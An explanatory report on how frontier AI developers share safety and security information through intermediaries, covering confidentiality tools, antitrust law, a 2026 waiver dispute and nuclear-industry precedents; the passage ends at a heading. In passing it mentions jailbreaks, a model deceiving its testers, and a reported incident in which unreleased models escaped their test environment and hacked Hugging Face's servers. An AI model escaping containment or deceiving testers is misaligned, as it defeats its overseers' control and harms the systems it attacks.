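# How AI companies share safety and security practices through third parties: confidentiality, governance designs and what has been tried

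## What AI companies could share and why they hold back

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They compete for customers, researchers and investment, and each learns things that would make the others safer, such as how an intruder got into its network or why a model kept deceiving its testers. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of such knowledge among these companies or between them and others. Incident reporting is narrower. It means notifying a designated body that an event meeting set criteria has happened, and the law often requires it.

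Companies can share safety and security information directly with each other, publish it, or give it to an intermediary that collects it from competing companies and passes some of it on under agreed rules. Nuclear operators and airlines have used intermediaries for decades, but AI companies started recently. A prominent example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that had six members when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) described it.

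Much safety and security knowledge still stays within the organization that produced it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's security tasks. The paper reports that failures and attacks that one organization discovers often remain unknown to others until they recur. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of flaw reporting, found little evidence that developers pass outside researchers' flaw reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same weakness.

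### Security, alignment and decisions

The knowledge at issue is of three kinds: information security, alignment research and decision processes.

Information security means protecting a company's systems, above all its model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some of the security knowledge worth sharing concerns hiring. According to Gekker and colleagues, North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A company that caught such an applicant could tell its rivals what gave the fraud away, so that they could check their own staff, without revealing anything about its models.

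Other security information is riskier to share. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would send all three complete reports of break-ins that reached the model weights. They would share lists of known vulnerabilities in their training software and hardware only with governments, because attackers could use those lists.

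Alignment research covers methods for making models behave as their developers intend, and how those methods fail. Kolt and colleagues' biosecurity examples include fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) that makes a model refuse to help anyone obtain dangerous pathogens, and defenses against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around such refusals. Suppose a company finds a phrasing that defeats its model's refusals, then a way to retrain the model to resist it. Rivals would want to know both. But the company may hesitate to share them, because the phrasing might also work on rivals' models and the retraining method may have taken months of paid research.

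Decision processes determine who may stop a training run or a release, and on what evidence. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that each company set up a review board with members from its safety and security teams, and have staff complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risk before the company publishes a finding or shares a model. Another company could copy this arrangement without seeing any code. It would most like to know whether the board has ever refused a release, and whether management then went ahead anyway. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, developers would disclose this by describing both their internal review procedures and the occasions when the procedures failed or nobody followed them.

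These kinds overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced alignment technique is both a capability of the model and a protection against risk, so it is unclear whether other developers should receive it. They give worked examples rather than a precise definition.

### Gaining from a rival's safety, and withholding anyway

AI companies have reasons to care whether their competitors are safe. One is that the public may not distinguish between them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous expert expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. New rules after an accident would bind the careful companies too. The companies also face the same state-backed intruders, so a warning from one victim is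 useful to the next target. Wasil and colleagues add that pressure to rush is weaker when the few companies in a race are careful and recognize each other as careful, so a company that learns how its rival makes release decisions may feel less need to cut its own tests short.

These gains alone are not enough to get a report written. Suppose writing a report imposes a burden *c* on its author, in staff time and exposure, and the report is worth *b* to each of five rivals. The group gains whenever 5*b* is greater than *c*, but the author receives none of that benefit. Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. If six companies each contribute one report, each bears *c* and receives 5*b*, so each company gains whenever 5*b* is greater than *c*. If any report counts as a contribution, though, a company can get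 the same access with the least burdensome report as with a candid one.

The cost *c* has several parts, of which the most familiar is the exposure of trade secrets. An honest account of an incident may describe an unreleased model or how the company trained it, which the company especially wants to keep from competitors. The problem is worse when a safety finding also improves capabilities, because the company cannot remove the commercially sensitive part without removing the useful finding itself. If a company shares a test showing that a model can discover software flaws unaided, other developers learn of a danger, but they also learn that the capability is achievable.

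Companies also have reason to withhold information hazards, which are true information that could enable harm if it spread. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can disclose withheld information later but cannot take back what it has disclosed. They also argue that indiscriminate release favors the least careful developer, since it gives knowledge to those who will add the fewest precautions. This is mainly an argument against publication, but it also applies to sharing with any group that includes a careless recipient.

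Legal liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to object even when its safety staff want to share. A written admission that a safeguard failed may become evidence in a lawsuit. Antitrust law is a separate concern because it restricts some exchanges between competitors. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may also deter some developers from testing rigorously. Disclosure can embarrass a company even if nobody sues. A company that reports its near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) can look more dangerous than a rival that reports none, so companies hesitate to go first without some assurance that the others will follow.

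These drawbacks are greater for some practices than for others. A draft report posted to an online forum in 2024 sorted common safety practices by the risk of collaborating on them. The lower-risk group included risk assessment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model), third-party audits, incident reporting, background checks and segregation of duties (ensuring that no employee can alter, release or leak a model alone). The author thought companies could usually share good practice in these areas widely, by publishing it or through a large industry body. The author preferred direct exchange or a more exclusive body for the higher-risk practices, which included model evaluations, alignment techniques and cybersecurity.

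The sorting rests on the author's judgment, which the draft calls subjective, and it is not entirely consistent. The summary table rates the downside of sharing as *high* for incident reporting, because a report may alert other companies to a new capability, and as *low* for information security. Both ratings contradict the text. The slip probably arose because a practice such as "incident reporting" may be too broad for one rating. A completed incident report may reveal a great deal even though the blank form reveals nothing. Similarly, details of one company's actual defenses may reveal far more than a general security standard.

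### What an intermediary can do

Open publication reaches the most people and requires no new institution, so it works very well for risk-assessment templates. It is a poor way to share anything an attacker could use, and a company gets nothing in return for publishing embarrassing information about itself.

Direct talks between two companies solve the first of these problems. Felstead prefers them for deep technical work because two companies can exchange staff expertise and resources and make binding commitments. He sees a convening body as a complement. But in direct talks, each company knows whose failure it is hearing about. Direct talks also become harder to arrange as more companies join, since each pair has to agree its own terms and six companies form fifteen pairs.

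An intermediary can withhold the source's name from readers and still take their questions back to the source. It can compare reports from different companies and find, for example, that odd login attempts at four of them were part of one campaign. It can also remove commercial detail before anyone else sees it. Kolt and colleagues describe a safety incident report that would include the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing resources and data. Two rivals cannot remove such details for each other, because one of them would have to read the full version first.

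Gekker and colleagues favor a dedicated organization modeled on the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that firms in finance, energy and health care use to share security warnings. They acknowledge that its analysts would need to understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, a combination that is still rare. They also note that the center would become a target, since a single intrusion could expose the weaknesses of every member.

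### Confidentiality tools and how they fail

De-identification removes the details that would show who supplied a piece of information. How well it works depends on how many possible sources are left. Suppose an intermediary circulates an unsigned report of a security failure among six companies. A reader at one company knows that the report is not its own, so without other clues, each of the other five has a one in five chance of being the source. If the report mentions a technical detail that fits only two of the five, perhaps a type of training hardware, the chance for each of those two rises to one in two. If industry gossip then makes one of them seem three times as likely as the other, the chance for that company rises to three in four, which leaves it little anonymity.

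The same method gives much stronger protection in airlines' safety programs, where pilots report their own mistakes. The hardware detail ruled out three of the five candidates, or 60 percent. Ruling out 60 percent of 10,000 pilots (a round number for illustration) would still leave 4,000. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, it takes thirteen or fourteen facts to single out one pilot in 10,000, but only two or three to single out one company in five. Many pilots also fly the same type of aircraft, whereas a frontier developer is describing a system that it alone built. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may recognize a developer from the evaluations it ran.

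Repeated reports make the source even easier to identify. If one report fits companies B and C, a later one fits B and D, and a shared turn of phrase shows that the same people wrote both, the source is B. Many researchers at these companies know each other personally, so such clues are not hard to find.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, is more optimistic. It calls anonymizing and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and cites aviation's reporting programs as evidence. This may well be right for insurance, because insurers want loss data from the many businesses that deploy AI as well as from developers, and a large pool of deployers is more like the pilots than like the six companies. The same engineering would not hide the source of a report in a small group, because however carefully the text is edited, readers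 would still have only six companies to consider.

An intermediary can remove more detail, but another company may need to know the type of hardware to check whether it is exposed. The intermediary can also hold a report until a second company describes the same weakness, which makes both companies slightly harder to identify. However, this delays the report, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a vulnerability discovered today may become irrelevant within months as models change.

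Aggregation combines several companies' figures into a total or an average. Having few members is again a problem, because each member can subtract its own figure from the total, and two members who share their figures can subtract both. If the intermediary publishes a total for five companies and then republishes the same period after a sixth joins, the difference between the totals is the sixth company's figure. Aggregation also removes much of the detail that makes a report useful. A security team can learn from a count of nine intrusions that there is a problem, but not which weakness to fix.

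Under use restrictions, the recipient instead gets the detail but accepts limits on its use, for example that a report may be used to reduce risk but not to improve a product. Gekker and colleagues want such rules to be enforceable and backed by technical controls. Enforcement is easier for documents than for ideas. An engineer who has read how a rival made its model more reliable cannot forget it when she returns to product work, and an outsider looking at the next model will rarely be able to tell whether she used it. The restriction is no burden when the information is about hiring fraud, but with alignment techniques it may be impossible to separate safety use from product use.

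Graded distribution gives some readers more information than others. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) called for this kind of tiered disclosure in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Cybersecurity teams already have a common set of labels for it, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international forum of incident-response teams maintains. The sender picks a label that tells recipients how widely they may share the information. The rules below come from the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

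| Label | Who may have the information | What a sharing center may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Pass it to nobody |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization, where staff need to know | Pass it to members only with the sender's permission |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know | Its management may pass it to members, if the sender gave it to the center |
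| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not public channels | Pass it to members within that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Pass it on freely |

An AI developer that sends a report to a center under plain AMBER allows the center's management to show it to every member, including every rival in the group. To keep a veto, the developer has to choose AMBER+STRICT. If a sender uses GREEN without defining the community, recipients may assume it means cybersecurity defenders in general. In conversation, where people share much of their candid information, listeners should treat anything unlabeled as CLEAR.

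The labels rely on trust because, as CISA states, the protocol is not legally binding, overrides no legal obligation and is not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) commits US agencies to follow the markings only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". A label therefore doesn't protect a company's information from a court order or a public-records request. The labels also restrict sharing rather than use. Someone holding an AMBER+STRICT document may not show it to an outside organization but may still act on it to protect that organization. That is sensible for information about a computer virus, but a company sharing a training method would worry that competitors could use it.

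The remaining tool is access without copying, in which an outsider examines the information on the company's premises or machines and leaves with only conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors who would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would check a developer's safety and security claims against it. Such access avoids the central store of secrets that makes a sharing center attractive to thieves. But an auditor with several clients still remembers what she learned at one when she works for the next, and the company may steer her toward favorable records. For other developers, the main limit is that they may learn little from her conclusions. A finding that access controls are adequate reveals no secrets, but it doesn't help other developers improve their own controls. If the auditor adds enough detail for a rival to copy the controls, the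 company must again decide how much to let that rival read.

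## Antitrust law and legal protection for sharing between rivals

A company willing to share its safety findings with a rival may not know whether the law allows it. Antitrust law is meant to keep competitors deciding independently about prices, products and output, so agreements between them are suspect. Using a third party does not by itself ensure that sharing is legal, because companies can coordinate through an intermediary as well as directly.

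### How courts judge an exchange

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must therefore prove an agreement, express or implied. Felstead explains in a 2025 paper that a developer that decides alone to pause work on a model is unlikely to violate Section 1. Courts have also refused to infer an agreement merely because rivals watched each other and behaved alike.

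Courts usually judge an agreement by one of two standards. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they presume harm and do not consider the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, a detailed inquiry into whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

An exchange of information with no further agreement normally falls under the rule of reason, though a court may also read it as evidence of a secret agreement. The exchange is riskiest when the information is current, specific to one company and commercially sensitive. Felstead's examples of sensitive information include future prices, product strategies, customer data and projected release dates. Rivals can plan around an upcoming release date more easily than an old one, and company-specific figures can reveal a company's plans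 that an industry average would hide. The risk is also higher when there are few competitors, because they can coordinate more easily.

Recent cases about pricing software show how antitrust law applies to intermediaries. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), claims in two federal appeals courts survived if the software pooled competitors' non-public information and failed if it processed each client's data separately. Safety reports need not contain prices, but the rulings suggest that using a shared vendor does not by itself protect companies from antitrust claims.

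The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a company that has satisfied the federal agencies may still end up in court. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits and can ask for three times their losses.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its founding treaty, is broader in that it covers more than agreements. It also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, and decisions by associations of companies, which could include the rules of an industry forum. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission's acting competition chief said in March 2026, when discussing pricing algorithms, that the Commission can pursue a case by showing a concerted practice or an information exchange, without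 a formal agreement. Article 101 exempts cooperation that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Joint safety research would fit that exemption more easily than a joint delay.

### A jailbreak, a storage plan and a promise to wait

Suppose an engineer at one AI company sends three messages to a counterpart at another. In the first, she shares a jailbreak that works on her company's model, so that the other company can test its own. In the second, she describes how her company stores its model weights. In the third, she promises that her company will delay its next release.

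Sharing the jailbreak carries little antitrust risk. It reveals no prices, customers or plans, and the rival can use it to improve its product sooner. The message becomes riskier if it also describes the unreleased model the engineer found the jailbreak on, because the rival then learns about a future product. She can usually leave out that description without weakening the warning.

The storage description is current and specific to one company, but most of it isn't commercially sensitive in the antitrust sense. How staff obtain the encryption keys doesn't reveal what the company will sell or at what price. Hardware quantities might, since they could indicate the size of the next model. A court would probably assess the exchange under the rule of reason and count better protection against theft in its favor. The greater worry with this message is that a thief might read it. A later agreement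 that all the companies buy secure hardware from one supplier would need its own analysis.

The promise to delay is much harder to share lawfully, because the promise itself is the sensitive part and removing details would not help. If the rival accepts it or promises the same in return, the two have agreed to give customers less, or to give it later. That looks like an output restriction, which courts ordinarily condemn per se.

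How hard the case is depends on who commits to what. Felstead works through four versions of a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but without any commitment. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement.
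- Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them reports a failed test. Felstead sees a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
- Developers sign separate agreements with the same auditor, and each promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another company. One company's failed test still suppresses another's output, so the auditor does not remove the problem.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

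Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests could at least support an argument for the rule of reason. Courts have sometimes been more lenient when they had little experience with an arrangement, or when an industry needed some cooperation to offer its product, as sports leagues need common rules. The comparison with sports is weak, though, because AI companies have released many models without agreeing on when to release them.

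Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety gains against harm to competition. Developers could reply that safety is part of a model's quality and so part of competition. That argument is stronger for an exchange that makes every model safer than for an agreement that keeps a model from customers.

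An intermediary can reduce antitrust risk by reporting that a model failed a test, giving the technical reason, and leaving each member to decide what to do. If the members have promised beforehand to stop when they receive such a notice, it triggers a joint restriction. This distinction matters less for a body that only collects technical accounts, such as the proposed exchange for AI agent incidents, than for an industry standards authority that might set conditions for release.

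### Official guidance and review letters

The most useful official guidance for AI companies is a joint statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. It said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, says the statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. By analogy, the statement supports sharing the jailbreak and probably much of the storage description. The same analysis concludes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about release timing or the pace of development.

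The broader *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000, created "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research where at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers much. If all the leading companies join a safety project, their combined share is large and few comparable efforts remain outside it.

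The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how Sherman Act law had developed, according to the Lawfare article *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the AI Central newsletter, reports that the two agencies opened an inquiry on replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. The replacement was still in preparation in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Justice Department published a memo on AI in December 2026, but it dealt with how corporations should control their own use of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

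A company can describe a planned course of conduct to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department generally replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue. Many requests concern joint ventures or information sharing, so a request about a safety exchange would not be unusual.

Even a favorable letter gives limited assurance, because it states only what the department intends now and the department may change its mind. The leadership of its antitrust division changed repeatedly in 2026. The head left in February, an acting head was in charge in April, and another official was running it by September while the president's nominee waited to take over. A letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. Felstead suggests that developers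 may have avoided asking for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. An intermediary could make one request covering a standard set of exchange rules, so that no member would have to present its own plans alone.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has gone further than guidance for some security information. Under the 2015 Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. This exemption does not cover price-fixing, market allocation or exchanges about future competitive planning. A promise to delay a release would therefore not be exempt just because it was made in a security discussion.

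The Act also provides legal protections that Traffic Light Protocol labels cannot, and these address some of the lawyers' other objections to sharing. It bars lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving threat information if they follow its rules, which include removing personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. A company that gives such information to the federal government does not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege, and the information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

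These protections are temporary. Congress let the Act expire on September 30, 2025, then revived it that November for less than three months through a stopgap spending law. Felstead, writing in Lawfare in March 2026, still treats the antitrust exemption as in place. But because the Act needs repeated renewal, an intermediary can't base a permanent arrangement on it, and the intermediary's members have to check the current end date before relying on it.

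Whether the Act covers misbehavior by a company's own model depends on what the model does. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. This definition does not require a human attacker or an outsider, so it could plausibly cover a 2026 incident in which unreleased models escaped their test environment and hacked the production servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (mentioned in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

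A model that deceives its testers or explains how to grow a pathogen may be just as worrying without attacking any information system, but reports about it would probably fall outside the Act. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. One that makes an AI agent steal files fits the definition well, but one that only gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer may not, because the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording already covers relevant research shared between AI companies, but he would still have Congress add AI explicitly.

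### The case for new protection

Felstead mainly argues in both works that uncertainty deters cooperation even where the law would allow it. He concedes that mutual testing, incident sharing and joint model development may be unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. But a company under commercial pressure has to weigh an uncertain safety benefit against the cost and publicity of an investigation, and may decide not to cooperate.

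His evidence that this is happening is weaker than his account of the law. Anthropic asked for antitrust guidance in a 2024 submission to a federal agency, so at least one developer considered the uncertainty worth raising. He also points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones, and he suggests in the Lawfare article that fear of regulators may explain this. Reluctance to show a rival an unreleased product would explain it equally well, and an antitrust exemption would not remove that reluctance.

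One of his proposals builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That law guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets participants limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. Participants who win a suit may recover their legal fees. The law's definition of a joint venture includes testing models and exchanging research information, so it probably already covers companies that contract to design safety tests together. Informal exchanges fit less well, because the guarantee applies to making or performing a contract.

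The 1993 Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to permit pauses tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also favors a Law Reform Institute draft bill, modeled on the 2015 Act, that would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" for reducing the risks of frontier models. The Institute would let the agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

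These proposals serve different needs. For technical exchanges, companies mainly need legal certainty, which guidance could provide fairly easily. A pause agreement needs a change in the law. Companies also have the most to gain from abusing an exemption for pauses, because a delay that protects the public may also protect the leading products from competition.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

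US antitrust officials were watching cooperation between AI companies before anyone publicly proposed a slowdown. In April 2026, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI daily. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he was open to new approaches but would still pursue unlawful collaboration.

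The dispute began on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The waiver may be broader than "narrow" suggests. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says it would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

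OpenAI took a different position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. On September 15 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed several weeks of safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said the talks required no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a broad agreement to slow development. If so, Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since exchanging threat information and agreeing on the pace of development raise different legal questions.

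Federal officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use both to keep competitors out. On September 17 Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official then in charge of antitrust, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for a meeting. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. Perfil published Bloomberg's account of his remarks in Spanish as *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

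Three weeks later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This need not contradict Woodward, since the companies may have made contact after he spoke, or approached the FTC and Congress but not his office. The report suggests that at least some of them wanted more than clearer guidance on sharing threats.

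Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for sharing a warning about a jailbreak, but it would not reassure companies that wanted to agree on a pause.

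On September 18, before the agencies had clarified anything, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in a California federal court, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They cite his waiver request as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

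The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. A company can publicly support a slowdown without committing to one, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The suit still shows why lawyers might discourage even open discussion of the pace of AI development. Companies have less reason to ask for permission if the request can be used as evidence of conspiracy.

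A narrower proposal in Congress, drafted by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the text had gone into the annual defense bill. Its mention of loss of control would help protect sharing about the model misbehavior that the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover. An exemption for sharing information would not by itself authorize a joint pause. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) says AI legislation is unlikely to pass quickly, with elections approaching and military spending expected to take priority afterward.

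Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate releases, and many of them favored agency guidance or review letters. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but companies could lose the assurance they relied on when they set up a sharing arrangement.

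## How nuclear operators and airlines share safety information

The American nuclear and airline industries both built their sharing arrangements after an accident that repeated an earlier, less serious incident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Nobody passed the lesson to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

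In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance to descend toward Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for alerting pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

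Nuclear utilities created a body that inspects plants and keeps its findings about each one private, whereas aviation authorities created a reporting system that publishes the reports it receives and destroys the record of who submitted them.

### INPO and its members

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, influenced partly by the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island. They had reason to care about each other's plants, because a second accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this predicament. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling, and credited INPO with much of the change that followed.

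The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its work in a January 2025 chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC is the federal agency that licenses reactors and enforces the rules. INPO has neither of these powers. It is a nonprofit whose 22 members include every organization licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million, or $5 million per member on average, and most of it comes from dues. Utility chief executives sit on its board. Its staff judge plants against standards of "excellence" that INPO writes with the industry and that often go beyond federal requirements.

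### A plant evaluation

INPO begins evaluating a plant long before a visit, using operating data the plant sends each month. A monitoring leader follows about six plants and looks for early signs of decline. A team visits each plant roughly every two years, alternating between full reviews, which follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and smaller visits at the midpoint between them.

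A full review team usually has 18 to 25 people. Some are permanent INPO staff, some are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and others are peers from other plants on short assignments. INPO expected utilities to supply about 650 such peers in 2025. A maintenance manager from one company may inspect another company's maintenance and bring ideas back to her own plant. The midpoint visit has a core team of four, one of them from the industry, and INPO adds people if the plant has been doing badly.

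The visitors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refueling, startups and fire drills. They compare what they see with written criteria for 15 areas and look for signs that staff put production ahead of safety. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the result to the utility's chief executive in person. At this meeting the team may also share impressions it cannot yet document, such as a sense that managers have stopped listening to engineers.

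INPO keeps evaluation results private because staff would otherwise be less frank with the visitors. Members may not distribute INPO's reports outside their own organizations, and INPO expects them to use the information to improve their plants, not to gain a competitive advantage. It does not share the details of one plant's evaluation even with other members. In the years Rees studied, however, chief executives learned each other's scores at a closed annual meeting, where INPO's president showed each utility's name beside its result.

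INPO shares general lessons more widely than evaluations. A plant must report the most urgent events to INPO within six business days, and others within 30 or 90 days. INPO's analysts look for causes that could recur elsewhere and issue reports at four levels. The top two levels contain recommendations that members must act on, and evaluation teams later check whether they did. The lower levels only provide information. For example, after emergency shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023, INPO traced the equipment failures to four systems and called for repairs involving both plants and suppliers.

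### Pressure from peers, insurers and the regulator

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. In response, senior executives carried out a review and gave INPO more authority. If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive now speaks to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a final step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

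Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor evaluations. Federal rules require nuclear plants to carry property insurance, and many utilities buy theirs from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns. Its members have authorized INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer. Poor results can raise their premiums, which is harder for a utility to dismiss than criticism from a rival that may seem self-interested.

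The NRC does not routinely receive the reports. Under an agreement with INPO, it gets some of the operating data, and its staff may observe certain evaluations if the utility consents. Confidentiality does not cover violations of federal rules. If INPO finds one, it tells the utility's managers so that they can report it, and if they do not, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1985 an INPO study concluded that the plant's performance was still declining. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, lists 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving personnel. INPO's president wrote to the utility's chairman that standards there were "unacceptably low". Only the NRC could close the plant, and it did not order a shutdown until March 1987,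 after learning that operators had slept on duty.

INPO's confidentiality has had gaps. The campaign group was able to quote the letter, and INPO documents held in government files have also become public. The NRC (2020) lists INPO's evaluations of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants, from 1982 and 1983, among documents that it released in response to a freedom-of-information request.

### Evidence that INPO made plants safer

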